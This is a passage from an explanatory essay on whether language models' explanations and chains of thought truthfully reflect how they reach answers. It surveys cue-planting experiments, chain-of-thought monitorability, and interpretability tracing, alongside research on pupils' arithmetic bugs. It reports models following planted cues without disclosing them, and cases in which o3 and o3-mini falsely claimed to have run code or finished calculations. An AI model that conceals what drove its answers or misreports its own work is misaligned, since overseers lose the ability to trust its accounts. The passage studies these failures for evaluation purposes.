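2. They put the same question again with a cue that points to a different option, usually a wrong one. The cue may be an expert's supposed opinion, an answer key hidden in the formatting or a mark beside the option.
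3. If the model switches to the option that the cue names, the cue probably caused the switch. Since models sometimes change their answers anyway, the researchers also estimate how often this would happen without the cue.
4. A person or another model reads the explanation and records whether it mentions the cue.

If an explanation uses the content of the question to justify the new answer but doesn't mention the cue, it leaves out a cause of that answer, because the model would have answered differently without the cue.

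In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) applied this design to after-the-fact explanations, using 2,116 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The cue was a sentence stating that a domain expert had concluded a certain wrong option was the answer. The three main models chose that option about 22% of the time without the cue and 64 to 68 percentage points more often with it. Eftekharizadeh asked the model in a later prompt why it had chosen its answer.

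| Model | Rise in choosing the cued option (points) | Explanations crediting the cue, all questions | Where the model had followed the cue | Where it had resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 | 1.75% | 1.84% | 1.12% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8 | 0.43% | 0.53% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 | 6.43% | 3.12% | 16.70% |

A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, followed the cue much less often, on 29.7% of questions, and also credited it in no more than 1.8% of explanations. The higher figure for Qwen3-8B, 6.4%, overstates how often it disclosed the cue's influence, because most of those mentions came from questions on which it had not followed the expert. Where it had followed the expert, it credited the cue in about 3% of explanations.

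The models were small and had their step-by-step reasoning switched off, and the experiment stopped each explanation after 48 tokens, roughly three dozen words. Longer explanations might have eventually mentioned the expert. A search of all the explanations found eight mentions that the original count had missed, seven of them because the text ended just before the relevant noun. Still, when asked directly for their reason, the models almost never began by mentioning the expert.

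An explanation might draw on the cue without naming it, so Eftekharizadeh also looked inside the models. In Llama-3.2-3B, Eftekharizadeh could tell almost perfectly from the internal state which option the expert had named. Erasing that information shifted the model's prediction of how its explanation would begin, but only by 0.28% as much as changing the expert's opinion did. Repeating the procedure with scrambled labels, which made the erasure meaningless, still produced 61% to 76% of the erasure's effect. The experiment therefore neither establishes nor rules out that the explanation used the real cause.

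### Reasoning written before the answer

A chain of thought can also omit what influenced the answer, even though the model writes it before answering. Miles Turpin and colleagues tested this in 2023 by adding cues to prompts for GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. The cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36%, and only one of the 426 explanations the researchers read for cue-driven answers mentioned the cue. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the test with six kinds of cue and newer models trained to reason at length before answering. Barez and colleagues report that the chain of thought mentioned the cue about 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

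Later results vary more. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions. When a cue changed the answer, the share of chains that acknowledged it ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Cues that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer were acknowledged least often, at 35.5%. These figures depend partly on how the chains are classified. Young found in a companion study that using a different method to classify the same kind of text can change the measured rate by up to 30 points. A difference between 25% and 39% is therefore hard to interpret unless the same method was used for both models.

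An examiner may never see the chain of thought at all. Many systems write their reasoning in one place and a tidier answer, with its own justification, in another. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, compared the two texts in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading cue:

| Where words related to the cue appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
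| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

None of the 819 answers from GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the cue, but 93% of its reasoning texts did, according to a keyword search. The search probably exaggerates the gap, because the reasoning often runs to thousands of tokens and can contain listed words such as "pattern" or "source" for other reasons. Still, it is clear enough that the reasoning mentions the cue more often than the answers do that an examiner should ask for the reasoning and not rely only on the justification in the answer.

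Newer models still follow simple cues without mentioning them. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on questions that each model could already answer correctly. All eleven followed a plain answer planted in the surrounding text more often than chance. The rate at which they followed it without mentioning it, minus the rate at which they pick that option anyway, ranged from 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B and Nemotron3-120B to 38 for GPT-5.5. OpenAI shows outsiders only a summary of its models' reasoning, so the reasoning may have mentioned some cues that the summary left out. An examiner who receives the same summary still wouldn't see them.

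Whether an agent discloses a cue's influence also depends on where the cue comes from. An agent that drafts advice may look up its user's emails and adjust its position to the views it finds there. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models with identical text about a user's preferences, placed either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. It measured how often the chain of thought recorded the decision to tailor the answer, which is a stricter test than whether it mentioned the preference. Every model recorded the decision less often when the text came through the tool, with differences ranging from 8 percentage points on GLM 5.2 to 77 on OLMo 3.1-32B. The decision was also recorded less often when the model had to infer the preference from raw emails or notes than when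 a summary stated it. Instructing the models to say where each piece of information came from and how it shaped the answer narrowed the gap in unrecorded tailoring between the two sources on seven models and widened it on four. On some of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because unrecorded tailoring increased when the preferences were in the user's message.

### What a missing cue proves

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation which leaves out a cue may be incomplete without being false. A model's computation involves a very large number of operations, and any readable account has to leave most of them out. They reproduced the usual result on three small models, where at least 80% of cue-driven answers came with a chain that did not mention the cue. But replacing the whole chain with three dots changed the answer in more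 than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% in one, so the chains had some effect on the answers. They also found that part of a cue's effect can pass through the written reasoning even when the reasoning never mentions the cue, as when a professor's opinion shifts the argument that leads to the answer.

Zaman and Srivastava's other experiment is less useful to examiners. They sampled the model repeatedly and estimated the probability that at least one chain of thought would mention the cue. With 16 samples, this probability reached almost 90% for one model when the cue was a professor's opinion. More samples made little difference when the cue was hidden in formatting. They take the increase as a sign that the explanations are incomplete. But an examiner normally receives one explanation, and it is no safer to rely on just because one of fifteen others would have named the real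 cause.

Whether an omission undermines an agent's claim to have used a procedure depends on what the agent left out. Suppose a model says it chose B by comparing the melting points of two metals, but doesn't mention that a professor had recommended B. If it would have chosen A without the recommendation, the comparison did not settle the answer, and an examiner would be wrong to credit the answer to it. If the model left out only how it recalled the melting points, the examiner can still credit the comparison. Experiments that plant cues, such as the professor's recommendation, select the first kind of omission by design, so they cannot show how often explanations are wrong when no cue is planted. Without a recommendation to follow, the same model may well choose by comparing melting points.

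Some errors appear without a cue. Barez and colleagues describe chains of thought in which a model calculates the third side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value, 13, without mentioning the change. The other two sides are 5 and 12, so following the written steps gives a perimeter of 33, but the model answers 30. Here the stated procedure is worse than the one the model used, so an examiner who took it literally would underrate the model.

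An explanation can also misstate what drives a whole series of decisions. In *Evaluating LLM Understanding via Structured Tabular Decision Simulations*, Li, Xu and Li (2025) had nine models predict outcomes in 15 sets of tabular data from areas such as healthcare and finance. They asked each model which columns mattered and compared its reply with the columns its predictions depended on. The two often disagreed, even for models that predicted well, and only a few models both predicted accurately and correctly identified the columns they relied on. This test is closer to what an examiner needs than one that uses a planted cue, because an agent that names a procedure is making a claim about many cases.

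### Claims to have run code

Program code is one of the clearest explanations a model can give, but a model can cite a sound program that it never ran. In April 2025 Transluce, a non-profit research lab, published an investigation of a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3. The model had no tool for running code in these conversations. When a user asked for a large random prime number, it gave a number that was not prime and said that it had generated and tested the number with a program. When the user pointed out the mistake, the model said that a copying error was responsible and that the original number was lost. In another conversation, it claimed to have done a calculation on its own laptop, outside the chat.

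A standard test for primes covers every whole number and almost never errs. If the examiner believed the model's claim to have used it, a single explanation that names this test could earn full marks on a whole branch of the scope, even though the model's answer was wrong.

Transluce found that OpenAI's earlier reasoning models made similar claims, and made more of them than its GPT models of the time. Transluce suggested that one reason was that OpenAI removed the chain of thought from the conversation after each turn. When a user then asked how the model had reached its answer, the model could no longer read its chain of thought. Training may have rewarded giving a confident account over admitting this.

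Halstead and Westover describe a related case with o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model. They gave it code and asked for the result, insisting that it carry out the algorithm exactly as written. Requests like this exceed what the model can do, and they found that it often claimed success even though its chain of thought showed that it knew otherwise. They call this intentional deception, a stronger charge than the Transluce cases require. In either case, an examiner who can read the chain of thought can easily check whether the model carried out a long calculation in writing, because doing so leaves a long trace.

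### When the model needs to write

The best argument for trusting a chain of thought is that a model sometimes needs it to reach the answer. A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can carry out in sequence before producing the next token. To carry out more, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) concludes that on sufficiently difficult tasks, models of this type must use the chain of thought as working memory. This guarantees only that some of the reasoning appears there, so other reasoning that influenced the answer may be missing.

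METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) tests this idea. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gave models maths problems they could not solve, along with clues to the answers, so a model that answered correctly must have used the clue. Some of the 131 clues stated the answer outright, while others hid it in a calculation or a puzzle. METR first asked each model to decode the clues without any reasoning text. If the model gave the right answer at most 1% of the time, METR counted that clue as requiring written reasoning.

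Among 21,272 runs with clues that required written reasoning, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed the steps of decoding the clue nor mentioned using one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 25% acknowledgement rate is far lower, but the results differ partly because METR accepted a chain of thought that showed every major step, even if the model lied about where the steps came from. In one of METR's illustrations, a model gives the real steps, multiplying 8 by 2 and adding 7, but claims to have seen them in a dream. When METR checked only whether models admitted using a clue, they were not reliably faithful even on complex clues. METR also used an unusual prompt to get the models to rely on clues consistently, which may have made them more open about doing so.

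An examiner could still accept the looser standard. If the reasoning under a problem about prime factors says that 8 times 2 plus 7 is 23, a reader can see that this calculation does not solve the problem. METR used a separate model as a detector and gave it the problem and the reasoning, but not the clue. The detector identified 99.3% of the runs that had used a clue and correctly classified 96.2% of those that had not.

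Scott Emmons and colleagues reported a similar effect in 2025 for Google's Gemini models. Dhoot and colleagues tested for it in their eleven models by hiding the planted answer behind a calculation. Silent following then fell close to chance for most models, and from 38 points to 5 for GPT-5.5. The experiment cannot show whether the models were unable to decode the cue in silence or were less willing to follow it once they had to spell it out.

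Whether a model needs to write depends on the model as well as the task. Dhoot and colleagues measured this need by comparing a model's accuracy with and without a chain of thought. For multiplying large numbers, the gap was substantial for most of the eleven models. It was between 44 and 56 points for GPT-5.5, but at most 12 for Claude Opus 4.8. If Opus 4.8 writes out a long multiplication, the writing may be accurate, but a correct product is little evidence that the model needed it. As models improve, they can answer more of the questions an explanation covers without writing. However, silent following did not exceed 30% for any combination of model and type of cue, even where the model could decode the cue without writing. Dhoot and colleagues suspect that training has made this openness a habit. If so, different training could remove it.

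### Steps that carry the answer

A more direct test is to change the written steps and see whether the answer changes. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took chains of thought that had led to correct answers, put an error into one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. With Gemma-2-9B, the error led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, where the model normally scores 86.5%. The figure was 22.3% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, where the model scores only 57.9%. The type of error explains little of the difference between benchmarks. Changing a number misled the model 64.5% of the time on the multi-step arithmetic in BIG-Bench Hard, about 16 times as often as on GSM8K.

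Jia and Mu may go too far in describing the steps on easy problems as decorative, because an agent that checks its steps would also be expected to recover from a planted error. If a pupil finds "23 times 7 is 181" in the working, knows better and still gives the correct final answer of 1,081, that does not show that the working was decorative. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, a model trained for reasoning, followed the errors less often across the board, which Jia and Mu attribute to its habit of verifying its work. A low rate of following errors therefore has more than one explanation, although a high rate is good evidence that the model uses its written steps.

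In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) restart the model 50 times from each point in the chain, without changing the steps, to see how often it reaches the same final answer. In one geometry problem, a remark about a possible error in a point's coordinates raised the share of runs reaching that answer from about 52% to 94%. An almost identical remark earlier in the chain had changed nothing. Language models that read the chains were poor at identifying the influential steps, especially when the answer was correct. Influential steps were rarer on easy sets of problems.

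Du and colleagues found that when Qwen3-1.7B had its reasoning mode on, 61% of its responses were already likely at the first step to reach a correct answer, compared with 24% when it was off. They describe such problems as effectively solved before the response begins. But that likelihood takes into account all the reasoning still to come, so it doesn't show that the later steps are unnecessary. A pupil who always multiplies correctly on paper is also likely to succeed from the first line, but still has to work through the rest.

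*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) gives stronger evidence of early commitment. The researchers predicted instruction-tuned models' final answers from their internal state just before the chain of thought began. On most tasks, the prediction ranked a randomly chosen positive case above a negative one more than 90% of the time, where guessing would do so half the time. Pushing the internal state along the direction they had found for predicting the answer often reversed it. In those cases the model had at least a strong leaning before it began the chain of thought, which may have served mainly to justify that leaning.

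### Before and after the answer

A chain of thought is most useful to an examiner when the model writes it before answering a question it cannot answer without writing. The examiner can check this by asking for answers to similar questions without any reasoning. If accuracy collapses, the written steps deserve weight as evidence of what the model did. If accuracy hardly changes, the chain may still be true, but the fact that it came before the answer is no longer evidence that it is. An explanation is therefore more informative on a difficult question than on an easy one, though the model may not use the same method on 7 times 8 as it did on a six-digit product.

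An explanation requested afterwards has no such support, but it may still be right. If the original chain of thought remains in the conversation, the model can read and summarise it, though the examiner would do better to read the chain directly. If the chain is gone or never existed, the model has to rely on whatever traces the decision left in its internal state, or infer a likely method from the question and the answer. The expert-cue experiment gives little reason to assume that the model uses such traces, so its explanation is best treated as the agent's guess about its own method.

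## Does the agent apply the procedure every time?

Suppose that the pupil really did multiply 23 by 47 in the way the explanation describes. The examiner still has to assume that the pupil will use the same steps for 36 times 58, for products with six digits, and for a question about the price of 58 boxes at £36 each. This can go wrong in four ways:

- The pupil doesn't recognise that the method applies. Faced with the boxes, the pupil adds 58 and 36.
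- The pupil switches to another method, such as rounding the numbers and multiplying 60 by 40.
- The pupil slips while carrying out the steps, for example by taking 6 times 8 to be 46.
- The pupil stops early and hands in 288, which is only 36 times 8.

These failures affect different questions. Slips can happen on any question but are more likely on those with more steps, so how often an agent slips on some questions is a reasonable guide to how often it will slip on others of similar length. Whether an agent recognizes that the procedure applies depends on what the question looks like, and it may get every bare product right and every word problem wrong. Whether it switches to another method often depends on the numbers, because people and some language models have more than one way of adding. Stopping early mostly affects long questions and does little harm if the agent admits it, since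 "I don't know" can score more than 0.

When an agent doesn't apply its stated procedure, its answers alone don't always show why. Someone who states a principle about one runaway trolley and doesn't follow it in the next case may have overlooked that it applied, or may have abandoned it.

### Faulty procedures in pupils

Brown, Burton and colleagues (1977) reported in *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* that, in their experience, pupils follow procedures remarkably well but often follow the wrong ones. Teachers commonly assume that pupils get sums wrong because they follow procedures erratically. One boy, whose teacher believed for much of a school year that his errors were random, wrote down the digit he should have carried and dropped the other one whenever a column came to ten or more. For 2,975 + 1,828 he gave 3,191 instead of 4,803, and every digit of that answer follows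 from his rule.

The same boy got 17 + 8 right. The researchers suspected that he did small sums by a different method, perhaps counting up on his fingers. If so, an explanation of 17 + 8 would have described a correct procedure that works for any addition, but he would have used a different one for larger numbers.

Brown and colleagues called such faults *bugs*, after errors in computer programs. A bug predicts which questions a pupil will get wrong and which wrong answers the pupil will give. VanLehn (1983), in *Felicity Conditions for Human Skill Acquisition*, gives the example of pupils who borrow past a zero without changing it to a nine. They answer 98 to 305 − 117 (the right answer is 188) but get 315 − 117 right. A computer program that analysed the work of thousands of pupils found 76 different bugs in subtraction. Slips, such as answering 5 to 7 − 3, follow no such pattern, and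 experts make them too.

*Towards a Theory of Impasse-driven Learning* (VanLehn, 1987) reports that pupils' bugs come and go over short periods, often without any teaching in between and sometimes in the middle of a test. A few well-chosen questions may therefore not reveal a pupil's bug. *Repair Theory* (Brown and VanLehn, 1980) proposed that this happens because the pupil's procedure is incomplete. On some questions the pupil reaches a step that seems impossible to carry out, improvises a way past it, and may improvise differently the next time.

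Borrowing in subtraction shows how this happens. The textbooks in VanLehn's sample introduced it with two-column problems only, where the column to borrow from is both the next one to the left and the leftmost one. In 365 − 109 these are different columns. A pupil who learned both descriptions may borrow from the neighbouring column and get the correct 256, borrow from the leftmost column and get 166, or add ten to the 5 without taking one from either column and get 266. VanLehn found one pupil who did all three on a single test, borrowing correctly on two problems, from the leftmost column on seven and from no column on three. On VanLehn's account, the pupil followed the same underlying procedure throughout the test and changed only the improvisation.

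After a two-column problem, this pupil could have explained borrowing truthfully. A teacher would have taken the explanation to cover three columns as well, although the pupil's procedure covered only two. Checking a single longer problem might also have misled the teacher, because it could have been one of the two longer problems that the pupil got right.

### Defining a concept and using it

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* tests whether language models can use concepts that they define correctly. The paper observes that people misunderstand a concept in only a few typical ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables, for example, will make the same mistake in every haiku. A small set of questions, which the paper calls a keystone, can therefore rule out every common misunderstanding. The paper treats a correct definition as a keystone for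 people. If a model gives the definition and then misuses the concept, the paper calls the failure a potemkin, after the fake villages of legend.

The researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models were Llama-3.3, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL. Of the 224 definitions, 94.2% were correct. When a model had defined a concept correctly, the researchers then asked it to classify examples (is this pair of words a slant rhyme?), generate examples under given constraints, and edit examples, for instance by completing a haiku with a missing part.

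| Task | Reported failure rate | Share of tasks failed |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Generating | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing | 0.40 | 40% |

The first row needs converting because a model that guesses between yes and no is right half the time. The paper doubles only the share of wrong classifications, so that a rate of 1 in that row means no better than chance. Models differed most in generating examples, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed 23% of the time and Qwen2-VL 62%. DeepSeek-R1, the only one of the seven trained to reason at length, did slightly better than average at classifying and worse at editing.

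In a separate test, nine models each produced an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a new query, judged whether it was an example. A model with a mistaken but consistent idea of a slant rhyme would still give matching answers. The models contradicted themselves on about 11% of examples overall, which the paper doubles to a score of 0.22. GPT-4o did so on 32% and o3-mini on less than 2%.

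However, a contradiction doesn't have to come from a confused concept. In the paper's opening example, GPT-4o correctly explains the ABAB rhyme scheme, fills in a poem with a word that doesn't rhyme, and then recognises that it doesn't. It evidently could apply the rule when checking a line but failed to apply it while writing one.

In another automated test, the models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered them, and graded the answers. They also graded versions they had deliberately made slightly wrong. In 31% of cases, the grade was not the expected one. The paper calls this a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a model may also overlook its own errors. It is not a lower bound on how often an agent departs from the procedure, because the model may have given a good answer a bad grade, and an examiner scores the agent only on its answers.

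A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, argues that people also memorise definitions they can't use, and that the study has no human comparison group. This is a fair objection to treating a definition as a keystone, because the paper gives examples of errors that people who understand the concept would supposedly not make, but didn't measure how often people make them. The post also argues that doubling inflates the failure rates, and it halves all three to correct for this. Halving is right for classification, but it reduces the 40% rates for generating and editing to 20%, which is too low.

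The study is stronger evidence against giving credit for definitions than against giving credit for algorithms. Leyton-Brown and Shoham would not accept a definition of the sunk cost fallacy as a procedure, since applying it takes judgement. The researchers relied on behavioural scientists to label 40 posts from a Reddit forum for signs of bias. When they required several correct classifications as well as a definition before crediting a model with a concept, its chance of getting ten more right rose only modestly. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates are weak evidence of how often current models fail.

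*Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) tested newer models on rules that leave no room for judgement. The models read the record of a rock-paper-scissors match and had to identify the players' strategies and continue the match. Some players chose each move by applying a fixed rule to the opponent's last move. In one version, the researchers supplied the true history at every round and asked only for the next move, so earlier mistakes could not affect later predictions.

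| Model | Next move correct, strategy identified correctly | Next move correct, all cases |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reasoning | 97.2% | 93.3% |
| GPT-5 | 89.5% | 82.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 70.0% | 54.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, chat | 66.7% | 52.5% |

Applying such a rule takes a single look-up, yet GPT-5 got about one move in ten wrong even when it had identified the player correctly. When the models continued the match freely for 1,000 rounds, the share of continuations that kept strictly to the rule fell slightly at first for the stronger models and then levelled off. If each round had carried an independent 1% risk of error, almost no continuation would have been error-free by the end. This suggests that whether a model kept to the rule was largely settled early in the match.

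### Following a procedure for 95 steps

A model can't misremember a procedure that the prompt spells out. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) gave models two numbers and a list of steps that each added, subtracted, multiplied or divided earlier results. The model had to carry out every step and return the last result. They tested 15 open-weight models on 55,000 such problems. The models ranged in size from 1.5 billion parameters to GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2.5. On average, the first answer was correct for 63% of 5-step procedures and 20% of 95-step procedures.

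Some decline is unavoidable if every step carries a risk. If an agent gets each step right with probability *q*, independently of the others, and never recovers from an error, it completes *n* steps correctly with probability

qⁿ.

With *q* = 0.99 this gives 95% for 5 steps and 38% for 95, so the models did worse at both lengths. No single value of *q* fits both results. A *q* of about 0.912 matches the models' 63% at 5 steps, but then only about one 95-step procedure in 6,500 would succeed. A *q* of about 0.983 matches their 20% at 95 steps, but would give 92% at 5.

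But the two figures are averages over very different models and problems. If half the attempts had a per-step reliability of 0.99 and the other half only 0.80, the averages would be 64% at 5 steps and 19% at 95, close to the observed values, even though no step is harder than the one before it. The weaker half would fail early, so nearly all the successes on long procedures would come from the stronger half. An examiner therefore can't use the average curve to determine how reliable a particular agent is, or whether its steps become less reliable as it goes on.

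Some errors also have more to do with the numbers than with following steps. Accuracy was about 35 percentage points higher for addition and subtraction than for multiplication and division. Repeated multiplication produced results larger than 10¹⁹⁰, and some divisions had a divisor close to zero, yet answers had to match to three decimal places. Panda and colleagues found that the size of the result did not fully explain the decline. Keeping track of earlier results also mattered, and average accuracy fell by a further 24 points when steps could use results from up to seven steps back instead of only the most recent ones.

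Many models also failed to finish. As procedures grew from 5 to 95 steps, the share of responses with a readable final answer fell by nearly 25 points on average, so missing answers could account for more than half of the decline in accuracy. Models also more often wrote out fewer steps than the procedure required, though the researchers counted phrases such as "Step 12", so work in another format could look like a skipped step. GPT-OSS-120B instead often answered almost at once without writing the intermediate steps, which looks more like switching to another method than stopping early. Models hardly ever corrected a wrong first answer. Accepting any later answer in the same response raised average accuracy by only 0.03 points.

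By the same formula, an agent with a per-step reliability of 0.99 stays above a passing grade of 0.7 on procedures of up to 35 steps. The framework's other condition, the cap on ridiculous answers, is far stricter. If a wrong final result counts as ridiculous, the agent can make at most about one faulty step in 9,600 when every question takes 5 steps, and about one in 180,000 when every question takes 95. Reporting that it couldn't finish would lower the agent's average grade but wouldn't count toward the cap.

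### Rules spread over a manual

Professional procedures are harder to follow than a list of sums because the agent first has to find the rules that apply. In *Tasks over Application Manuals*, Soni, Murtaza and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on two such procedures. One was to read a hospital discharge summary and assign the diagnosis codes required by the official coding manuals, which include a 1,304-page index and a 1,942-page list of codes. The other was to calculate the offence level in a US federal criminal case, a number used to determine the sentencing range under the guidelines. The model could search the manuals, and the researchers tried four set-ups, from a single search to a chain of specialised agents.

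| Task | Cases | Best share of exactly correct results | Partial success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis codes | 1,000 | 1% | At most 37% of the required codes found |
| Offence level | 200 | 15.5% | Average error of 2.3 to 3.0 levels |

An exact match is a strict standard for diagnosis codes. Patients need about 13 codes on average, and a system that got each one right 90% of the time, independently, would produce a perfect set for only about a quarter of patients. Human coders also disagree, but Soni and colleagues argue that disagreement alone is unlikely to explain such low scores, since even the best set-up missed most of the required codes. Some of the misses may have occurred because the instructions in two of the four set-ups were to leave out unclear codes rather than guess.

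The sentencing errors are easier to interpret because the result is a single number. An error of three levels can change the recommended range by tens of months. In one set-up, 35 of the 200 cases ended without a response because the provider's content filter reacted to the text of the statutes. These cases also stopped early, but for a reason unrelated to the model's understanding of the guidelines. An examiner who tested only fraud cases might never see this failure.

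The researchers also read 50 failed runs and recorded where each first went visibly wrong. In 38, the model lost consistency with the procedure as a whole. On the coding task, it usually chose a wrong term or family of codes early on, then continued sensibly within the wrong branch. Seven runs stopped before the procedure was complete, and five missed a required element such as a mandatory reduction. Arithmetic slips were rarely the cause. Most failures came from not recognising which rule governed the case, and an explanation of such a run would read well from the second step onwards.

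### An irrelevant passage

The wording of a question can also make it harder to see that a familiar procedure applies. For *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) wrote 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems and a second version of each with an added passage, typically of 37 words, that looked relevant but changed neither the right answer nor the method. Thirty-eight models answered both versions five times each, with and without a request for a complete explanation.

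| | Original problem | With irrelevant passage |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation requested | 0.552 | 0.436 |
| Explanation requested | 0.622 | 0.491 |

Asking for an explanation improved accuracy on both versions but didn't reduce the loss caused by the passage. Models lost 11.6 percentage points without the request and 13.1 with it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Models that reason by default lost about as much as those that can't reason. Of the 38 models, 37 did worse with the passage, by as much as 27.3 points. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4, whose accuracy barely changed.

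The share of explanations with correct reasoning also fell, from 58% to 46%, according to a judge model, Grok 4.3. The final answer followed from the written reasoning about as often as before (85% of cases, compared with 86%). The models were mostly still applying the procedure they described, but it was more often the wrong one for the problem. An explanation could therefore be consistent with its own answer without showing how the model would answer another version of the problem. An examiner who assumed that the explanation of an original problem also covered the version with the extra passage would have been wrong for roughly a fifth of the problems that models had solved, even after allowing for any where the passage happened to help.

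Versions with an irrelevant passage belong in the scope, since Leyton-Brown and Shoham want it to include natural rephrasings and real questions often contain irrelevant details. Asking the same question again would not reliably expose the problem, because the models' answers across the five attempts were about as stable with the passage as without it. Akimitsu found that models without a reasoning mode tended to repeat one wrong answer, whereas reasoning models' answers varied more. The models also rated the problems with the extra passage as easier, so their ratings would have misled the examiner.

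### Newer models and checks between steps

Few of these scores come from the strongest current models. Panda and colleagues tested no commercial frontier models, and OpenAI has released more capable models since GPT-5. Research with newer systems does show improvement on a related failure, applying a procedure to a question it doesn't fit.

*Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) gave models calculations about beams, turbine disks and other parts, along with matching versions that had no valid answer, for instance because the load was already past the point of collapse. In both main comparisons, the newer model rejected more of the impossible versions for all five designs. One of the older or smaller models noted the difficulty in eight replies but still gave an answer. In five, it calculated values for a state that could not exist, and in the other three it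 changed the problem to make it solvable.

Newer models still sometimes take shortcuts on problems that do have an answer. The same study compared their answers with the ones known shortcuts would produce. Seven answers from Claude Sonnet 5 matched a shortcut's answer, including four that matched an oversimplified calculation of sudden buckling. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had one match each. These errors resemble the pupils' bugs, because the wrong answer can be predicted from the faulty method. But 24 of the 25 answers from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 fell into a leftover category with no named cause.

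Long procedures also become more reliable if something checks the work along the way. *REPOT* (2026) has models write a plan as a program and repair it from checkpoints when it fails. GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all with their reasoning switched off, each solved more of 378 block-stacking puzzles with repair than without it. The gains were largest for puzzles with four to six blocks. Some of the improvement may come from extra attempts, since the study didn't test on these puzzles whether repair works better than starting again with the same amount of compute.

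Checking each step can make an agent much more reliable over a long procedure. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and a check catches 99% of its errors so that it can redo those steps, about one error remains in every 10,000 steps. The chance of completing 95 steps correctly then rises from 38% to 99%. But to meet the cap on ridiculous answers over 95 steps, the check would have to catch all but about one in 1,800 errors.

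This calculation assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, which is reasonable for slips but not for bugs. A pupil who borrows past zeros incorrectly and checks 305 − 117 by doing the subtraction again will get 98 both times. Adding 98 to 117 gives 215, not 305, which exposes the error because addition doesn't involve borrowing.

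## What happens inside a model that adds two numbers and explains how?

Researchers can check both assumptions for addition. They can compare the method a model reports with the computation inside it, and check whether the model's answers to other sums match those the reported method would give.

### 36 + 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without written steps. They found two paths that run in parallel. One adds approximate values, a number near 36 and a number near 60, to get a total near 92. The other uses a memorised addition table for single digits to get the last digit of the total, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

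The researchers also asked the model for the sum in one word, then asked how it got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. When they traced how it computed 95 in this longer conversation, they found the same two paths. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, while its way of adding developed separately, as training adjusted the model until it predicted the right numbers.

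The model's claim that it used the method it described is false here, although part of the explanation is correct. The model did combine 6 and 9 to get the last digit, but nothing in the traced paths corresponds to carrying.

The two paths give the same answer as carrying as long as the rough estimate is less than five away from the true total. An estimate of 89 would have led to the wrong answer, 85, because that is the nearest number ending in 5. The estimate can easily be close enough for two-digit numbers, but for a total near 500,000 it would have to be accurate to one part in 100,000, so these two paths alone are unlikely to handle long sums. An examiner who trusted the model to do all addition would be relying on a method it did not use, for sums on which nobody had observed its real method.

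### How researchers trace a path

A model's neurons are hard to interpret because most of them respond to many unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a second network to reproduce what the neurons do using 30 million units called features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as a number ending in 6. For a single prompt, the researchers calculate how strongly each active feature affects later ones, delete the weak links and group features with similar meanings. The result is a diagram of how features influence one another as the model produces that one answer.

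The diagram describes the substitute network, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers suppress or swap features in the original and see whether the output changes as the diagram predicts. For example, the feature for adding 6 and 9 is also active when the model completes a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The volume appeared in 1995, which is 1959 + 36. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

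The same feature also helps the model predict times in a table of astronomical measurements. Part of the model's real method therefore covers questions that do not look like sums, and an examiner guided by its explanation of 36 + 59 would probably not have included them.

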